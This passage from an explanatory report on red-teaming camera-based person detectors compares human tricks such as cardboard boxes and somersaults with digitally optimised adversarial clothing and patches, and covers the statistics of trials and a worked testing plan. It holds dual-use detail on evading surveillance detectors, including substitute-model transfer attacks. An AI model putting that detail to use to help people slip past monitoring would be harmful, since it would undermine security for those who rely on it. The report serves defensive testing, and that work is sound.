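|---|---|---|---|
| Legs together or apart | together (39%) | together, by 7 points | yes |
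| Arms straight or bent | bent (25%) | straight, by 5 points | no |
| Seen from the front or from behind | from behind (30%) | from the front, by 3 points | no |

The check is rough because the shares come from the test pictures, and the detectors' training pictures may have had a different mix. But rarity predicts misses no better than a coin toss here. Detectors also more often miss people who have straight arms, have their legs together or are seen from the side. These people all tend to have a narrow outline with few limbs sticking out, which may be the real difficulty. If so, a tester should find that detectors miss more people in long coats than people with their arms spread, even if both are equally rare in the training data.

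### Diagnosing the cardboard box

Distribution shift is a weaker explanation for the two Marines under the box, because they were mostly hidden. They could get through only if the system failed to detect them and also did not respond to a cardboard box moving towards it.

There are at least three possible explanations, and each leads to a different test and repair:

| Possible explanation | Follow-up test | Result if the explanation is right | Repair |
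|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognise a covered person | Cut away more of the box on each approach | The model starts to detect a person as more of the body shows | Train on partly covered people, or add another sensor |
| The system has no class for a moving box | Pull an empty box along and read the model's full output | The output contains nothing for the box | Add a class, or report all moving objects |
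| The alarm rule ignores unknown objects | Pull an empty box along and compare the output with the alarms | The system registers the box but raises no alarm | Change the rule |

The first explanation could be true alongside either of the others. A test that recorded only alarms could not distinguish the second from the third, because the empty box would set off no alarm in either case. To tell them apart, the tester needs to see the model's output before the alarm rule is applied.

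The second explanation is plausible because many detectors have short lists of classes. COCO has 80, and cardboard boxes aren't among them. A detector trained only on COCO might label a box as a suitcase or miss it.

It would also help to have the Marines move in the same crouch without the box. If the system still missed them but detected people walking normally, their posture would be enough to explain the failure.

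A wrong diagnosis could waste work. Thousands of new pictures of half-covered people would not help if the box had hidden the Marines completely, and a new class for boxes would not help if the alarm rule still excluded them. A rule that flagged every moving object would probably have caught the Marines, but it would also flag litter blowing in the wind. No public account of the game establishes which explanation was right.

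### Which repairs work

More varied training data can remove a blind spot, but sometimes only a very narrow one. Alcorn and colleagues trained another classifier, AlexNet, on random poses of their 30 objects. The error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven objects from the same classes that were left out of the training, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. Training on one upside-down fire engine evidently did little to help the classifier recognize others. If detectors behave similarly, footage of somersaulting Marines might help a system detect somersaults but not cartwheels. Agarwal and colleagues suggest training on simulated scenes, but they have not tested whether this improves detection in real footage.

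Khoshkdahan and colleagues' results show that a repair can look good or bad depending on the measure. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, further training on pedestrians cut the effect of a hidden ankle on the smaller YOLOv12-S from 33 percentage points to 21, but the overall miss rate rose from 20% to 23%. With no threshold, the overall miss rate fell from 5.9% to 3.4%. The retrained detector apparently found more people but gave many of them lower confidence scores, so its owner would have to choose a new threshold and check how many false alarms it caused.

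Shams and colleagues propose setting a different confidence threshold for each part of the picture, based on how confident the detector usually is there. This raised the share of people that Faster R-CNN found by 3 percentage points. The method requires no new training, but lowering the threshold where confidence is usually low would normally also let through more false alarms.

Training on language seems to help models use shape. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, CLIP came closest to human performance, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guiding a network with language made it rely less on texture. That report is based partly on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, so some of the objections to Geirhos and colleagues' test may also apply to it. Training on language also doesn't remove every weakness. The labelled apple trick was possible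 because CLIP connects pictures with words. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) finds that most vision-language models become much worse at judging how far a task has progressed when the camera's viewpoint changes. Judging progress is a different task from detecting people, but the result suggests that viewpoint still affects these models.

Another sensor can supply information that the colour camera lacks, though each kind has its own gaps:

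- A thermal camera can detect a person in the dark, but cardboard blocks most of the heat that a body radiates. Insulating patches can also deceive it. Zhu and colleagues found that their patches worked better on people who stood than on people who sat, and that crossing the arms cut the success rate by about 20 percentage points.
- A depth sensor should expose a printed face or a painted wall, but it would be less useful against a silicone mask. Pointed at the Marines, it would have measured the shape of a box.
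- *HitoMi-Cam* proposes a camera that recognises clothing from the light it reflects in four bands of the spectrum. Because it ignores body shape, it could help to find people lying in unusual positions after a disaster. It could do nothing about clothes under a box, and it might report a jacket that somebody had left on a fence.

Video could help detectors catch both of the Marines' tricks. A single frame of a somersault may look like nothing in the training data, and a single frame of the other trick shows only a cardboard box. Over several seconds, both show something large coming steadily closer. Software that reports such movement doesn't need to recognise a person, so it should be harder to fool with a disguise. It would also report stray dogs walking towards the camera, unless another model could distinguish them from people.

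## Human and digital testing compared

All eight Marines got past DARPA's robot, and none of iBeta's 750 attacks got past Iris ID's device. Neither result establishes the true success rate, because a range of rates could have produced it. That range narrows with more independent attempts.

### What a count of trials proves

Suppose a trick has the same chance *p* of working on every attempt, and no attempt affects another. The chance of eight successes in a row is then *p*⁸. A 95% confidence interval usually leaves out any value of *p* that would produce a result this extreme less than 2.5% of the time. After eight successes in eight attempts, the lower end is the value for which

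*p*⁸ = 0.025

which is 0.63, so the interval runs from 63% to 100%. (Sandia's bounds use 0.05 because they give only a lower limit. By that rule, the figure would be 69%.)

The Marines' attempts were not independent, since two Marines shared a box. If they made only six separate attempts, the lower end of the interval falls to 54%. That figure still combines somersaults, a box and a tree as if they were one trick. The Marines tried the box only once, which gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%. That success proves the box could work, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how often it would work again.

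For a trick that never works, testers usually want only an upper limit. After *n* failures in *n* attempts, the one-sided 95% limit comes from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It is close enough for most purposes once *n* reaches about 30. For iBeta's 750 attacks, it gives 0.4%.

That limit applies to all five species of fake combined. The testers made only 150 attacks with each, so the limit for any one species is 3/150, or 2%. For an untested sixth species, *n* is zero, so no limit can be calculated.

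The attacks may not have been independent either. Suppose the 150 attacks of one species used ten masks, and whether an attack works depends entirely on the mask. The testers then have only ten independent results, and the limit rises from 2% to 26%. Borgstrom's letter gives the number of attacks but not the number of fakes.

### Why a search for failures can't give a failure rate

Suppose a camera watches the yard behind a warehouse, and its software should raise an alarm when anyone enters after closing time. At night, the software misses 90% of people who hold an open umbrella in front of them and 2% of everyone else. If one in 500 people who enter at night holds an umbrella this way, the overall miss rate is 2.2%.

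A red team that discovers the umbrella trick will report a success rate of about 90%, which is the rate for an intruder who knows the trick. The warehouse's own records, if they were complete, would show a miss rate of 2.2% for the people who normally enter the yard. Both figures are right, but calculating one from the other requires knowing how often people use umbrellas this way.

Searching for the best trick also makes it look more effective than it is. Suppose testers try 100 tricks three times each, and every trick works 20% of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds all three times is 55%. If the testers report only that trick, they will give its success rate as 100% instead of 20%. They can avoid this by running new trials of the chosen trick and counting only those. An optimiser's results need the same check, because it picks the best of far more candidates.

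An unsuccessful search is hard to interpret too. If testers try 300 different ideas without success, they can't use the rule of three to conclude that the success rate is below 1%, because the next idea may come from someone with a different imagination, and the 300 are not a random sample of what that person might try. The testers can instead report how many people searched, for how long and with what information, so that a buyer knows how much effort failed to find a weakness.

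### What each method can find

| | People in front of the camera | Digital search |
|---|---|---|
| Range of ideas | Anything people can think of and carry out | Only variations that the search allows |
| Number of trials | Usually tens or hundreds | Thousands to millions |
| Access needed | A place in front of the camera | The model, its answers or a substitute |
| Cost | Staff and site time for every trial | Mostly setting up, with cheap trials afterwards |
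| Repeatability | Approximate | Exact, with the same files and software |
| Realism | High if the site and its routines are realistic | Depends on the simulation |
| What it tests | Can include the camera, alarm rule and guard | Usually the model, sometimes the tracker |

Printed adversarial patterns fall between the two columns.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), by researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, shows the limits of a digital search. The researchers made patterns that look like military camouflage by scattering 256 points over a surface and colouring the area nearest to each point. The optimiser could move the points but not change the colours. On computer-generated people, a detector's average precision was between 0.59 and 0.70 with random patterns and between 0.26 and 0.29 with optimised ones.

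Each pattern has 512 adjustable coordinates, so the optimiser can search a very large number of designs. But it changes only those coordinates, so it could never find tricks such as a somersault or a cardboard box, or even try a different shade of green. Replacing the colours after optimisation largely removed the patterns' effect.

Researchers can define a wider space, but they have to think to do so. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) cites Brown and colleagues' observation that real attackers may go beyond the small pixel changes academics often assume.

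Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) are less impressed by human ideas. They write in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* that attacks designed by people rely heavily on human knowledge and usually work only against simple detection and identification software. They add that tracking and action recognition are hard for people to investigate. Their judgement comes from a survey of the literature, with examples of accessories such as masks, scarves and LED glasses. It is less persuasive about people who try things and watch what happens, because they don't need to understand the tracker. Some human ideas also work well in practice, as many of the disguises did in Petrelli and colleagues' tests.

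People can try very few variations of an idea, however. Bagley and colleagues say researchers tend to test digitally because physical experiments are slow and expensive. They also complain that physical studies often present isolated successes, which don't show where a patch stops working. With cardboard cut-outs, they could repeat the same scene at viewing angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. This is a useful compromise, but cut-outs can't crawl, crouch or change course as people can.

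### The case for digital testing

Digital search is better for seeking the worst case. If volunteers try 20 jackets and the detector spots the wearer every time, its owner still knows little about whether it would work on a twenty-first. An optimiser with full access to the model can adjust a pattern at every step to make detection less likely, so an unsuccessful search is more informative.

Testing still reveals only the worst case among the attacks that testers can try. Adversarial training looked like an excellent defence against the first set of clothes that Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried, but a poor one against the set designed to beat it.

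Stored images also make good regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work. The typical chance variation in a miss rate *p* measured over *n* independent trials is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At a miss rate of 5%, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points for 10,000 images and 3.4 points for 40 physical runs. A rise from 5% to 6% would probably be detectable with the images but not with the runs. Engineers can also rerun the same 10,000 images overnight after every update, but few companies would send volunteers back to the yard each time.

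The strongest argument for digital testing may be that it gives early warning of physical attacks. Nguyen and colleagues trace the field to a 2014 report that tiny changes to image data could make a network err. Two years later, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures, photographed them with a phone and found that many still fooled a classifier. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), Xu and colleagues applied the idea to clothing, with a shirt that evaded YOLOv2 64% of the time indoors and 47% outdoors.

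The reported loss from digital to physical tests is around 10%. That figure is presumably approximate, because the indoor and outdoor rates are 17 points apart and can't both be 10 points below the same digital result. Even so, a security team that dismissed digital attacks in 2014 would have had only five years before one worked on a T-shirt. The warning from digital tests can also exaggerate the danger, as it did for the camouflaged Peugeot, which most detectors still found most of the time.

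### The case for human testing

When a person gets past a camera, that success shows the trick is physically possible, because it worked despite the lighting, the lens and the tester's imperfect execution. The optimised duct-tape design from Two Six Technologies was exposed to these conditions only after the search for a design had ended, and it failed.

People can also expose failures caused by how parts of a system interact. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was wheeling her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) summarises the official investigation, which found that the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each change deleted the record of where she had been, so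 the software had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

Nobody was trying to deceive the car, but testers could have found the fault by wheeling various objects across a closed track, provided they used a dummy where there was a risk of collision. Testing the model on individual images could not have found it, because the fault lay in how the software responded when the label changed. A digital test would have needed the complete tracking software and a realistic sequence of frames, and someone would have had to think of including the bicycle.

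An attacker may also avoid having to fool the camera. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that someone with access to a computer network will often find it more practical to attack the AI through the network than to compute an adversarial example. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a report for the US Air Force, recommends adding attacks on the AI component to ordinary cybersecurity tests. A human red team can look for the easiest way in if its rules allow it to attack the network as well as try physical tricks.

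### RAND's test of what an enemy could do

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues wrote their study for RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces. They asked whether an enemy could use adversarial attacks to hide a valuable object from military AI. They did not study decoys, which produce false alarms instead of misses, or attacks delivered by hacking.

They first tested how much an attacker needs to know. A small image classifier identified 73% of ordinary pictures correctly. An attacker with a copy of the model cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had neither the model nor its training data, and who guessed its design wrongly, still cut its accuracy to 18% by developing the attack on a substitute model. Secrecy gave little protection in this experiment, although the team warns that results will vary and that its simple set of tiny pictures may have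 made the substitute unusually good.

Getting an attack to work outdoors was much harder. Zhang and colleagues designed patches with full knowledge of three detectors, then fixed printed copies to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). In image files, the patches cut detection to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, they could stop a detector from drawing one correct box around the vehicle, but not above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The paper gives no success rate for the real patches, so it is unclear how often they worked below that height.

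By one estimate, hiding something from an aircraft at a realistic distance might take a pattern the size of a football field. The size depends on the camera, since a longer lens would make a smaller pattern visible but would also give the detector a better view of the target.

The team also calculates that a patch with a 99% success rate would not hide a moving vehicle for long. At 30 frames a second, the detector would find the vehicle on average every

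1 / (0.01 × 30) = 3.3 seconds

which is often enough for good software to track it. As they acknowledge, this assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, which is unlikely for a physical trick. The vehicle could stay hidden for as long as the aircraft views it from a favourable angle.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that cheaper, more practical and more effective tricks often exist. They reproduced many published attacks but not all, and suspect that some papers showed only their best examples.

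The conclusion is well supported for patches on vehicles seen from high above, but less so for clothing seen by a security camera a few metres away, where the pattern covers far more pixels. Researchers have also had several years to improve their attacks. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that people in its optimised clothing evaded a detector more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, indoors and outdoors.

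### Human and optimised tricks against the same detector

RAND claims that simpler tricks are often more effective. Testing this directly would require trying improvised tricks, such as boxes and somersaults, and optimised patterns on the same camera system. No such study has been found, though one may exist. The closest experiments compare optimised patterns with ordinary camouflage.

The most detailed is by Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*. They placed computer-generated people in 20 virtual scenes, with 18 cameras and three levels of light, for a total of 1,080 images of each outfit and posture. The camouflage outfit included army clothes, a cap and snow goggles. The optimised outfit had patterns on eight areas of the clothing and accessories. The table shows how often one version of Faster R-CNN recognised a person:

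| Posture | Ordinary clothes | Army camouflage | Optimised patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 98% | 97% | 7% |
| Walking | 95% | 94% | 4% |
| Sitting | 98% | 94% | 46% |

The optimiser easily outperformed army camouflage, but the camouflage was a weak comparison. It hides soldiers from human eyes against a suitable background, but these scenes included bathrooms, living rooms and a market. Nobody had designed the camouflage to fool software or adjusted it after seeing it fail. The optimiser had full access to the detector and could make up to 2,000 rounds of adjustments.

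Its advantage shrank without that access. When Huang and colleagues tried the same patterns on YOLOv3, the detector still recognised 69% of walking figures, down from 100% in ordinary clothes. The team also stuck the patterns on volunteers, who were recognised as people in 23% of 3,693 video frames while walking and changing posture. The physical trials used patterns made from natural images as the comparison, so there is no result for a real person in army camouflage.

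Newer studies have similar controls. *AdvTiles* found almost no effect from ordinary camouflage on real people. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) compares optimised clothing with ordinary clothes and random patterns, and reports that the optimised clothing did best against systems that combine colour and thermal cameras. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) suggests that optimised patches would be more practical than nets for hiding aircraft, but it compares them with patches of random noise on stored images. These controls help to show that optimisation matters, but not that it beats human ingenuity, because nobody was trying hard to think of an alternative.

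Crude tricks did better in an experiment by the RAND team, but it involved sound. The team altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and gave them to software that identifies people by voice. It identified the speaker of an unaltered recording 82% of the time. The results for altered recordings were:

| Change to the recording | Speaker identified |
|---|---|
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimised noise | 70% |
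| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

This comparison gives the crude tricks an advantage. The team took the optimised noise from a method for fooling software that transcribes speech and used it on software that identifies speakers. An attack designed for that task might have done much better. The crude changes were also easier to recognise in the altered signals, so a defender checking for tampering might have caught them. The computed logos in Ji and colleagues' phishing test may have been at a similar disadvantage to the optimised noise.

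A fairer comparison would give both sides the same detector, budget and time. Five people might spend two days inventing tricks in front of the camera while an engineer spends the same money on computing and printing patterns. Each side would choose its best three entries, and new volunteers would try all six in random order, along with ordinary clothes. Running the comparison both with and without giving the engineer access to the model would show how much the optimiser's advantage depends on that access.

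### Combining the two methods

Testers can use both methods, because each can supply what the other lacks. The invented results below show how this could work for the warehouse camera.

The warehouse's owner starts by asking six people who know little about the software to enter the yard unnoticed. They spend a day trying whatever occurs to them. One of them holds an open umbrella in front of her and gets through twice in two attempts. This is a discovery, and nobody should report it as a 100% success rate. For every attempt, including those that fail, an observer records:

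- the trick, the person, their clothes and their route
- the time, light and weather
- the camera, software version and confidence threshold
- the model's boxes and scores, the tracker's output, any alarm and the guard's response
- what the person could see of the system's reactions
- whether the same person set off the alarm by walking normally just before or afterwards

The last item shows whether the system was working, and the scores and tracker output help to locate the failure.

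Other testers then vary the trick systematically. They walk across the yard with no umbrella, a closed one and an open one, by day and at night, 20 times in each condition. Within each session they mix the three in random order, so that a change in the weather can't pass for an effect of the umbrella. They count the runs that raise no alarm:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
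| Closed umbrella | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Open umbrella | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The trials with the closed umbrella rule out the possibility that carrying any object confuses the software. For the open umbrella, the 95% interval is 83% to 100% at night and 9% to 49% by day. The blind spot can now be described specifically, with figures from new trials rather than from the two successes that drew attention to it.

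Twenty runs in each condition leave many umbrellas untested, so engineers simulate 20,000 combinations of size, colour, tilt and camera height. They first simulate the six conditions the testers have already tried. If the simulation gave a miss rate of 40% for the open umbrella at night, they would have to improve it before relying on it elsewhere. An optimiser can help search the combinations, but only within the limits of what a walking person could manage, which the testers can measure in the yard.

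If the simulation predicts that a pale umbrella in front of a pale wall will fool the vision system even by day, testers go back outside to check. They also test a few randomly chosen combinations that the simulation predicts will fail, since they would otherwise miss any that actually work.

The engineers now look at the recorded scores. At night the model puts a box around the person's legs but gives it a confidence of about 0.4, below the alarm threshold of 0.5. They could lower the threshold, at the risk of more false alarms, or train the model on pictures of people behind umbrellas. They choose training and set aside some of the real footage for testing.

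After the repair, the testers make 30 new runs with an open umbrella at night, and the system detects the tester every time. By the rule of three, the miss rate in those conditions is now probably below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 runs without a miss. The engineers also replay a month of ordinary footage to count false alarms. They repeat the runs without an umbrella as well, because a repair that detected everyone with an umbrella but missed more people without one could leave the yard less secure.

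RAND's radar experiment shows why retesting a repaired detector with the trick that first fooled it is too easy a test. The team simulated metal reflectors on military vehicles, which cut a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector raised its score to 56%, but the team had retrained it on the same kind of reflector, placed at the centre of the vehicle, and did not test larger reflectors that might hide a vehicle completely.

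For this reason, the owner should keep some tricks secret from the engineers. Suppose the first six people also got through behind a duvet and behind a wheeled bin. The owner tells the engineers about the umbrella and the bin but not the duvet. If the repaired system then detects everyone behind an umbrella but misses people behind the duvet in 17 of 20 runs, the engineers have fixed only the tricks they knew about, and people behind other large objects remain a blind spot.

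Tricks held back for testing should differ in kind from those used in training. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) describes a model trained to spot adversarial patches on vehicles. The model found unfamiliar patches about as easily as those it had trained on. But two black-and-white patches were the most effective at hiding vehicles, probably because they differed from the ten patches in its training set. A test that added only more coloured patches would have missed that weakness.

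Finally, six new people try to enter the yard. They haven't heard about the umbrella, and they can adapt their attempts as the first group did. The observer records how long they take to find a trick that works. If the first group needed three hours and the new one needs twelve, the repair may have helped, although one group may have been more inventive. Any trick they find goes through the same trials. The duvet is no longer secret, so its footage goes into the regression tests, and the owner has to hold back something else for the next round.
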